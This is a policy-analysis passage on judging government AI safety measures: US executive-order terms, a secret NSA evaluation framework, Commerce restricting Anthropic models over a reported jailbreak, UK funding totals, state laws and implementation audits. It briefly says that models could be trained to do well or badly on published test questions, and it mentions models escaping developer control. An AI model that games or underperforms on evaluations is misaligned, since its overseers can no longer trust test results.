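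The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still meet the order's terms. An earlier draft, which Trump decided not to sign, was also voluntary but allowed up to 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

The order's score on obligation differs between officials and developers. Officials have specific tasks and deadlines. Developers have no duties and face no penalty under the order for not taking part, and one clause bars using the section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement.

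The order's precision is also mixed. The dates and responsible officials are clear, but the order does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The framework that followed reportedly defines one as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but people briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition. The classified threshold may be exact, but outsiders can't use it to judge whether the government has treated two developers alike.

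Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered. The director must consult other officials, but the NSA, which handles American signals intelligence and the security of military networks, also helps to set the standard. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch its errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards while cleared agencies keep the final decision. This would take extra time and money, though the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts.

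Under the formal rules, an NSA mistake would do little damage, because designation only leads to an invitation. The objection becomes serious if officials also pressure developers to accept.

The text is weakest on coverage. The benchmark concerns cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, or one that pursued aims its operators had not set, would not qualify on that ground. According to Axios, the framework also excludes open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A check before release should matter more for these models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model from its own servers.

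The best defence of the exclusion is that the review would have missed many of the relevant models anyway. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the open models that most worry Washington come from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which have little reason to volunteer for an American inspection. But American companies could have taken part. Some that work with open models didn't know whether they could submit one, and feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked government-approved.

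The order also directs agencies to strengthen the defences of federal networks and to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. Officials can do much of this themselves, so these provisions could reduce harm from AI-assisted hacking even if no developer joined the framework.

### What secrecy can justify

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official said the government did not have to broadcast a document to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for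 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

There are good security reasons to hide the benchmark. If the test questions were published, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers could see which techniques the government finds most alarming. A developer also needs to know that officials will protect an unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. According to Axios, the framework provides for high-security storage and detailed access logs, and limits employees' access during the review. Nolan took "employees" to include the developer's own staff. If so, the limit would help address a danger that many proposals miss, which is that companies use powerful models internally before anyone outside has checked them.

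None of this explains why the rest of the framework has to be secret. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 28 organisations accepted that the government might withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories included ARI, which campaigns for enforceable federal AI rules, as well as the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity. The organisations argued that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own.

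Critics outside the letter disagreed about what the secrecy concealed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Adam Thierer of R Street saw a de facto licensing regime, while Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public. Few people have read the framework, so it is hard to argue about whether it is too weak or too strong.

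The critics have the stronger argument. The White House could publish who conducts the reviews, how it chooses trusted partners and what happens after a bad result, just as an examination board can publish its syllabus while keeping the questions sealed. The secrecy also hurts the government, because although outsiders can't fault a confidential review for showing no results, they have no grounds for assuming it has produced any.

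### Real pressure without a formal power

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anyone who had read only the executive order would have expected the government to leave unwilling developers alone.

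The dispute was about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that a researcher at Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, had reported in Fable 5. David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Commerce gave no details of its concern in the letter, so outsiders could not settle the question.

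Commerce eased the ban on Mythos 5 on 26 June for a list of American companies and agencies, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on release procedures for current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving either model. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Fable 5 came back online on 1 July, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

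While the controls were in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and said in its launch announcement that the limited preview was at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The wider release followed on 9 July.

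A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, saying "no such permission is required or granted", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. That was formally true, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to a source in the earlier Axios report. Later in July, CNBC's sources claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners that received their cyber models early. The White House again called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

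It is hard to know how far Anthropic's experience influenced OpenAI. One source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Still, OpenAI accepted a restriction it disliked while its main rival had two models off the market, and seeing that may have made the request harder to refuse.

In the evidence grid, these events count for more than the order's wording. The government used a legal power against an unwilling company, and two developers changed how they released their models. That is strong evidence that the government's response as a whole was more than symbolic. The executive order should not get the credit, though, because Commerce relied on export law that was already in force. Pressure on developers also doesn't prove that risk fell. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, removing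 Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models.

### How long informal power lasts

The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. Commerce had regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, according to Just Security. Applying one to an AI model that people use over the internet was new, and whether the law allows it depends on what counts as an export.

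Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is a considerable stretch, because the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count. The essay also points out that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries but applied the ban to all foreign nationals.

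Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that access may in time transfer some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. The second is that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained what someone needs to build a tool for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that existing law does not clearly cover such access.

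A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. Because Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, a court may never rule on them. Commerce could then still use the threat of similar controls, since a developer deciding whether to resist would have to weigh the chance of winning in court against weeks without its best product.

A restriction may lose political support before it loses its legal basis. On the day CNBC reported the new control over partner lists, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic in June, warned that the United States could lose the AI race if it bogged itself down with rules that other countries ignored. Officials who can restrict a model by letter can also stop doing so without telling anyone. Formal executive orders are not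 permanent either. Trump rescinded President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. But a president cannot repeal a statute alone, and companies and courts can base their arguments on its text.

Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. An assessor can judge whether the informal power will last by watching whether officials apply the same standard to the next comparable model from a different company. So far they have acted case by case, using unpublished standards.

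### Britain's promised bill

Britain has had nearly the opposite problem. The Labour Party promised in its June 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The pledge was fairly clear about whom the rules would cover, and it committed a future Labour government to making them legally binding. After Labour won, the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's programme, contained a softer promise to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The government did not list an AI bill for that session.

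In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would come within the next year. It would turn developers' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and make the government's AI safety institute an independent body. In 2025 ministers postponed the legislation, and by that summer they were planning a broader bill, which would also cover copyright, for a later parliamentary session.

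A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a partial answer at the end of November, in a speech calling on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The magazine Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British bill. The legal duties promised in the manifesto did not exist nearly two and a half years later.

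The government has a reasonable argument for seeking international principles before passing a British law. Most frontier developers are American, and a British law might lead them to release models later in Britain without making those models any safer. International principles could reach more of them. But the two aims do not conflict, and a country that has already set binding rules for companies operating on its territory may find it easier to persuade others to do the same. American states have also passed such laws without waiting for an international agreement or a federal law.

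An unwritten bill scores zero on all five measures. There is still no bill, even if a defender can point to the voluntary testing that developers already accept. The promise has been politically useful, because each minister who repeats it can show concern about frontier AI while giving up little. If the government had lost votes or seats over the delay, the manifesto would have been a better example of tied hands.

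### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act create the kind of duties that the American executive order avoids. Both focus on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amendments gave New York's law this form, bringing it close to California's.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
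|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| **Main duties of large developers** | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new frontier model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new frontier model |
| **Deadline for reporting serious safety incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
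| **Who receives the reports** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Who can seek penalties** | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| **Maximum civil penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 covers more kinds of danger than the executive order. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Possible causes include help with biological weapons and a model escaping its developer's control, as well as cyberattacks. The law does not exempt open models.

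Obligation is high under both laws, but precision varies by requirement. An outsider can easily see whether a developer has published a framework, but the developer largely decides how strict that framework is. SB 53 does make a real change, because a large developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own published framework, which was previously only a promise. The developer can still loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

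The fines are small for these companies. One million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest companies. Repeated violations would cost more, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity and forces a company to hand over documents. But neither law gives officials a general power to stop a dangerous release, which the Commerce Department did in an afternoon with an uncertain legal argument.

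New York came closer to such a power. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only after legislators accepted changes that removed the ban and cut the fines. Matching California's rules has some merit, since developers can then spend less effort reconciling two sets of paperwork. But a late amendment that removes the only provision able to stop a release is the kind of sign an assessor should look for.

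SB 53 faced its first public test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this and argued that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, though it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows that when a law lets developers write their own rules, they also interpret those rules unless the attorney general takes the question to court. New York cannot enforce its law before 2027.

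Congress could also override the states. A bipartisan draft that circulated in June 2026 would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily displace certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. By then, the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. If Congress replaces SB 53 with a federal law, an assessor should compare the two laws' duties and penalties, because a federal law with wider reach could still require less of developers than California does now.

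## Following the money and the staff

The second question in the evidence grid is what resources an initiative has. Governments usually give one large number in reply, and it tends to combine sums that pay for different things over different periods. An assessor can make it usable by putting each item on its own row of a spreadsheet and making five separations:

| Separate | From | Where to check |
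|---|---|---|
| **New money** | Money that a minister has announced before | Earlier budgets and press releases, searched by programme name and by amount |
| **Cash** | Credits, access and staff time from companies | The terms of the offer, especially the price, the expiry date and the words "up to" |
| **One year's money** | A total for several years | Budget tables with a column for each year |
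| **Work on the named risk** | Support for industry | What the recipients have to deliver |
| **Money spent** | Money pledged | Spending estimates put to parliament, then audited accounts |

### The British package of October 2026

Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, announced a group of AI measures on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). News outlets put the package at about £600 million. According to Black Country Radio's *UK pledges to spend £600m to defend against AI health and security* (2026), the whole sum was for defending the public against AI threats.

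The government did not publish £600 million as a consolidated total. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the separate items and reached £621 million, of which about a third had little to do with defence. On Budget day, Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported two further items and a new total of "more than £700m". The items are:

| Item | Amount | Main purpose |
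|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing AI systems |
| National Agentic Security Unit (added on Budget day) | £40m | Responding to AI systems outside their controls |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Biological defence |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65m | Biological defence |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Cyber defence |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Cyber defence |
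| Cyber security for public services (added on Budget day) | £24m | Cyber defence |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | Investment in British AI companies |
| Research and development procurement | £60m | Buying from British AI companies |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | Regional growth |
| AI Economics Institute, over three years | £23m | Research on the economy |
| Chip design academy | £18m | Skills and industry |
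| AI challenge prize | £15m | Innovation |
| **Total** | **£685m** | |

The total is still short of £700 million. A promise of £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs might explain the difference. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) lists it separately from the AI Economics Institute, and three years of it would bring the total to £715 million. This is only a guess at how the headline figure was calculated, and if the institute's £23 million is part of the annual £10 million, the total falls to £692 million.

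About £160 million, or 23% of the £685 million, pays for testing AI systems or dealing with ones that escape control. Another £319 million (47%) goes to biological and cyber defence, and £206 million (30%) to industry, skills and economic research. A fair figure for Britain's spending on AI safety could therefore be £160 million or £479 million, depending on whether "safety" includes defences against people who misuse AI.

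The wider figure of £479 million is reasonable if the risk is misuse, since cyber defence can work without developers' cooperation. But citing it as evidence of work on loss of control would be misleading, because most of the money would do little if a frontier model began to pursue its own aims.

Some items also fit two groups. The Cyber Shield's £60 million includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies. The fund counts as cyber defence if hospitals and power stations end up using the companies' tools, but as industrial policy if it mainly strengthens a few companies. Until the government publishes what the winners must deliver, the best course is to leave the fund under defence and mark that classification as doubtful.

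### New money and old money

HM Treasury described the AI Security Institute's £120 million as "additional", and the record of earlier funding is consistent with that. The government gave the institute £240 million in the June 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This was part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, which Highways Magazine reported would cover the financial years 2026-27 to 2029-30. If the £240 million is spread evenly over the same four years, the institute was already due about £60 million a year before the Budget.

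The extra money raises the four-year total by half, but HM Treasury did not attach a period to it in the announcement. The effect on the annual budget depends heavily on that period:

| If the £120m covers | Annual budget while it lasts |
|---|---|
| One year | £180m |
| The three years from 2027-28 to 2029-30 | £100m |
| Five years | £84m, if the earlier funding also continues |

An institute can spend a one-year surge in funding on equipment or computing time, but would be unwise to hire permanent staff with it. Assessors can look for yearly costs in the chapter on policy decisions in HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026). An assessor who has only the press release should report the range.

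The government announced about £500 million for British AI companies three times. The June 2025 review promised up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit. Shortly before the Budget that November, ministers presented the unit again, with "almost £500m" in funding, according to BusinessCloud. *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* (Learmouth, 2026) reports that Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced a £500 million commitment to AI start-ups in March 2026. The similar amounts and purposes suggest that this was one sum of £500 million rather than £1.5 billion in total, though the March commitment may have been partly separate. Reeves had also announced the AI Economics Institute by March, so the institute wasn't new in October, but its £23 million may have been.

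Governments can also announce a measure first and its funding later. On 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to use frontier AI more widely in cyber defence and to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents, but they gave no sums. The Treasury's cyber funding followed on 24 October, and the £40 million agentic unit on Budget day. Ministers get several days of coverage this way, but each purpose is funded only once. Officials may still be settling the sums when the policy is ready, so splitting the news isn't a sign of bad faith.

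### What company credits are worth

The biosecurity lab has the most inflated headline figure in the package. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments". Only £100 million of this is public money. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

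Credits are worth something, but seldom their face value. A lab cannot use them to pay salaries or buy a freezer. The seller sets their price but pays only the cost of running its own machines, and almost nothing for credits that go unused. Suppose a lab is offered £200 million in credits and would otherwise have spent £15 million of its own cash on AI models over the life of the offer. The credits free that £15 million to spend on biologists. The value of the other £185 million depends on what the lab learns from experiments it wouldn't otherwise have paid for, which might be a great deal or very little.

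Access may be more valuable than the credits. Developers restrict what ordinary users can ask about dangerous biology, and a vaccine lab may need answers it can't get through a normal account. OpenAI is giving this access through its own Rosalind Biodefense programme, so the lab might have qualified for some of it without any government announcement.

Dependence on developers would be a serious problem for a body that decides whether their models are safe. It matters less for this lab because its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. If the lab succeeds, an outbreak will do less damage, whether the cause is an AI-assisted attack or an ordinary virus. The lab's work will not make the models less helpful to an attacker.

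The grid should list the lab's cash as £100 million over an unstated period, and the company support in a second column with its ceiling and conditions. Both columns should exclude the philanthropic money the government hopes for until somebody gives it.

### From a pledge to a payment

A chancellor's announcement does not itself transfer any money. In Britain, departments put their spending plans to parliament in documents called estimates, and later publish accounts of what they spent. Tracing a pledge through these documents takes patience because its name and amount can change. For example, the government announced £42 million for a programme called AI Exemplars, but an estimates memorandum from the UK Parliament lists it as AI Frontiers, with £40.5 million. The £1.5 million difference comes from the Barnett formula, which adjusts funding for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland when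 spending in England changes, rather than from a cut.

The AI Security Institute will be harder to trace because its parent department no longer exists. The Burnham government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in the summer of 2026 and moved its work to a larger business department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such reorganisations take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. The £120 million makes it less likely that ministers meant to shrink the institute, but managers could still be unable to sign contracts for months because nobody is sure who approves them.

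Even after a department has paid out money, the recipient may take a long time to use it. In June 2026, a year after the promise of up to £500 million, Reeves said the Sovereign AI Unit had made three equity investments and supported six companies with computing power. That is a normal start for a fund that is supposed to choose carefully, but it is far short of £500 million in use by British companies.

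By early December 2026 the October package was only six weeks old, too new to be fairly faulted for a lack of spending. The government can more fairly be faulted for giving few dates by which to judge the package later. Stan noted that the Treasury had not said when the new cyber tools would be in use, or how far they would act without human oversight.

### Comparing institutes across countries

National institutes are even harder to compare than items in one budget, because each government puts different work under the same name. These are some of the main public figures, with the adjustment that each one needs:

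| Body | Figure | What to adjust for |
|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom: AI Security Institute** | £240m, probably over four years from 2026-27, plus the £120m of October 2026 | Covers research and computing as well as testing |
| **United States: institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology** | Up to $10m for fiscal year 2024 | A ceiling for one year, which leaves out help from other agencies |
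| **Canada: AI Safety Institute** | C$50m over five years, announced in April 2024 | About C$10m a year, much of it for research by outside scientists |
| **Singapore: AI Safety Institute** | S$50m, announced in 2022 | The money was for a university centre that became the institute in 2024 |
| **Japan: AI Safety Institute** | No separate sum at its launch in February 2024 | Sits inside an older agency, so its costs are part of a larger budget |
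| **European Union: AI Office** | More than 140 staff planned in 2024 | Includes lawyers, economists and policy staff, many from an existing directorate |

Britain's earlier £60 million a year comes to about $80 million at the exchange rate used in news reports of the October package, about $1.33 to the pound. That is eight times the American ceiling for 2024. This gap exaggerates the difference between the two governments, because the National Security Agency also assesses frontier models, under Executive Order 14409, and its staff and computers do not appear in the institute's budget. A fair comparison would include everyone who tests frontier models for either government, but much of the American testing is secret.

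The most secure resources are appropriated, meaning a legislature has voted money for a stated purpose. An institute may also depend on borrowed resources, such as specialists seconded from another agency, time on a national supercomputer that scientists also want, or credits from a developer. These can be excellent, and an intelligence officer on loan may know more about cyberattacks than anyone the institute could hire. But the lender can take them back, and may well do so in a crisis, when both organisations need them. One way to judge this dependence is to ask what the institute could still do next year if every loan ended.

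Headcounts should be read with similar care. The AI Security Institute's website listed more than 100 technical staff in June 2026, besides those in policy, operations and strategy, which is a large team for a public body founded in 2023. The institute's leaders included former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ, although its director was an interim appointment. Its staff figure is more useful to an assessor than the European AI Office's 140 because it counts technical people in post, while the 140 was a plan for a whole office that also writes guidance and promotes AI.

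Dividing £60 million by 100 gives £600,000 for each technical employee. This figure includes spending on computers, research grants and the rest of the staff, so it is not an average salary. It is useful mainly for comparisons over time. If the budget rises by two-thirds and the number of technical staff hardly changes, the assessor should find out whether the money was spent on computing, given to outside researchers or left unspent.

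### Grants for safety research

Governments also pay for safety research outside their institutes. The British institute's Challenge Fund has £5 million for work on AI misuse and on keeping critical systems from failing, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Each project can receive up to £200,000, so the fund can support at least 25. A grant of that size might pay for one or two researchers for a year or two, but it would buy few large experiments on frontier models. The government also hoped the fund would raise public confidence and lead more businesses to adopt AI.

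The Alignment Project is larger and more closely tied to loss of control. It funds alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their operators intend. The British institute launched the project in July 2025 with about £15 million, offering computing power and grants of up to £1 million. Its partners included the Canadian institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser were among its expert advisers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries.

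The £27 million is therefore not all British public money, and an assessor should list the partners' shares separately. The fund's managers have selected 60 projects, but the outputs that matter for safety are methods that somebody else can test. Most of the funded researchers had been at work for less than a year by December 2026. Under the grid's rule of thumb, first results are due 18 months after the announcement, in January 2027, and a research programme should get longer. It is too early for a verdict, but an assessor can already ask each project's researchers which frontier model their method could run on and who would agree to run it.

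### Whether the work would have happened anyway

Additionality is the part of an activity that would not have happened without the funding. Even a programme that picks excellent scientists may have little additionality, because they might have done the same work anyway.

The best evidence on what a grant achieves comes from comparing applicants who narrowly missed one with those who narrowly won. The two groups are alike in most respects, so a difference in their later work is probably due to the money. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this approach to study applicants to the US National Institutes of Health in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011). They found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. One likely reason is that many unsuccessful applicants found other funding.

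A grant could add more new work in AI safety than in medicine, or less. AI safety is a younger field with fewer established funders, so a rejected applicant may do something else. But people who understand frontier models are scarce and have plenty of offers, including from developers with their own safety teams, so a grant may move a researcher from one safety project to another. The second project may still be more useful to the public because the researcher is free to publish.

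In an invented example, a fund spends £20 million on 50 projects, or £400,000 each. Its managers then follow 50 rejected projects with nearly the same scores and find that 20 went ahead with other money. If 20 of the funded projects would also have gone ahead without the fund, it added only 30 projects, at about £667,000 each. That may still be good value, but it is two-thirds more than the £400,000 in the fund's annual report.

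The managers of the Alignment Project could make this estimate fairly cheaply if they keep the scores of rejected proposals and ask those applicants a year or two later what they went on to do. They could also ask winners whether they had worked on AI safety before. A mathematician who moves into the field because of a grant is better evidence that the funding led to work that would not otherwise have happened than a well-known safety researcher whose other grant has just ended.

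Partners' money, such as OpenAI's £5.6 million, likewise counts as an effect of the programme only if the partner would not otherwise have spent it on similar research. Matching contributions often impress ministers, even though a company can make one at no cost to itself by relabelling part of an existing budget.

### Safety budgets and capital spending

Critics often compare government AI safety budgets with what technology companies spend on data centres and chips. In January 2025, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year to June 2025, about a thousand times the British institute's earlier budget of about $80 million a year. Capital spending across the industry has risen since, so the ratio would look worse today.

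The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio depends on choices that are seldom stated with it. If the October money is spread over three years, the institute's budget is about $133 million a year and the ratio becomes one to 600, although nobody has tested anything yet. Microsoft's data centres run ordinary customer services as well as training frontier models. The company's figure also leaves out what it and its partners spend on their own safety work. Counting the developers' safety teams would raise the safety side considerably, though those teams answer to the companies they check.

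The ratio does indicate how hard it is for a public body to keep up. Developers and institutes compete for the same specialists and chips, and a company with a thousand times as much money can outbid a government for either. Testing also gets more expensive as models improve. In July 2026 the British institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper ones could understate a model's cyber abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails a hacking task on a small computing budget may succeed on a larger one, which a well-funded attacker could afford.

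Suppose a test consists of 200 tasks with ten attempts at each, and each attempt costs £50, so the whole test costs £100,000. If testers need a hundred times as much computing in each attempt to see what the model can really do, the cost rises to £10 million. That is a sixth of a £60 million budget, for one model and one kind of danger. These prices are invented, but they illustrate why an assessor should compare the institute's budget with the cost of testing a year's frontier models thoroughly and on time, rather than with capital spending. If the budget covers only half of those models, the assessor can measure the shortfall and a minister could fund it.

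None of these ratios measures how far risk has fallen. The British institute's share would double if Microsoft cancelled half its data centres, even though no safeguard had become stronger. It would also double if the institute doubled its budget and developers ignored its findings.

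## Checking whether promises were carried out

Governments often report that they are implementing a policy. This claim is hard to judge because one policy may contain dozens of instructions, and officials may have finished some, started others and forgotten the rest. An assessor can check it by listing the instructions and looking for evidence that each was carried out. This shows what an initiative delivered and, where companies made the promises, some of what developers changed.

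### Turning a policy into a checklist

Suppose a government promises that its AI safety institute will test leading models before release, publish its methods by 30 June and deepen cooperation with allies. The assessor should check these as three separate promises. Anyone can check on 1 July whether the methods are online. Checking the testing promise requires a definition of "leading", which the assessor should write down before finding out which models the institute tested. Almost any meeting would count as deeper cooperation, so the assessor should list that promise separately as too vague to check.

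The assessor then sets a standard of evidence. A reasonable one is a dated document from the responsible body that shows the finished work, which rules out a press release saying that work has begun. It helps to record where the search took place, so that someone else can repeat it, and to have two people code the duties independently. These codes cover most cases:

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
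| **Done** | The evidence meets the standard; note how late it was |
| **Partly done** | The work exists but lacks something the text required |
| **Not done** | The responsible body admits it, or the work had to be public by now and isn't |
| **Not publicly verifiable** | The work could exist without leaving a public trace |
| **Declared out of scope** | The responsible body says the duty does not apply to it |
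| **Withdrawn or replaced** | Someone with authority changed the duty before it fell due |

"Not done" and "not publicly verifiable" are easy to confuse. If an order tells an agency to post a plan on its website by May and the plan isn't there in June, the agency has failed. But if the order tells the agency to consider AI when drawing up its budget, finding nothing about it on the website is very weak evidence that the agency didn't do so.

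### The first Stanford audit

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), researchers at Stanford University, applied this kind of method to American federal policy in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. They went through two executive orders and a statute from 2019 and 2020 and picked out each instruction, such as that an agency "shall publish" or "shall consider" something. This gave them 45 duties they could assess. The audit shows how well American agencies carry out instructions about AI, but it can't be used to judge the safety of frontier models, because most of the duties concerned AI research or the government's own use of AI.

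The researchers searched public documents in October and November 2022, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where an instruction was ambiguous. They found:

| | Duties | Implemented | Could not confirm either way | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Leadership Order (2019)** | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| **Trustworthy AI Order (2020)** | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| **AI in Government Act (2020)** | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
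| **Total** | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

These counts are calculated from the paper's percentages, after correcting two errors. The summary table swaps the headings "implemented" and "not implemented". It shows two-thirds of the AI in Government Act as implemented, although according to the text, agencies missed all four of the Act's deadlines. The text also gives the number of implemented duties as 11, but the 27% beside that number corresponds to 12.

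The paper's abstract reports that the researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the duties as implemented. They found only seven duties, or 16%, that agencies had clearly missed, and could not confirm whether another 26 had been carried out. A fair summary therefore gives the implementation rate as a range, from 27% if agencies carried out none of the unconfirmed duties to 84% if they carried out all of them.

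The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months after the deadline. Agencies with regulatory powers then had until May 2021 to publish plans that followed the guidance. By November 2022, only five of the 41 agencies that were probably required to publish a plan had done so.

Even those five plans differed greatly. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI, directly or indirectly, and four regulatory actions it planned to take. Both departments would get the same mark on a checklist that records only publication, so an assessor should grade the content separately.

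The measured rate of compliance also depends on which agencies are counted. Under the Trustworthy AI Order, agencies had to publish lists of the ways they used AI. Lawrence and colleagues found no published list for 76% of 220 agencies and sub-agencies. The share was 62% among those with more than 400 employees, and 47% on the count most favourable to the government. Some of the missing lists may not have been failures to comply, because neither the order nor the guidance made clear whether an agency that used no AI had to say so.

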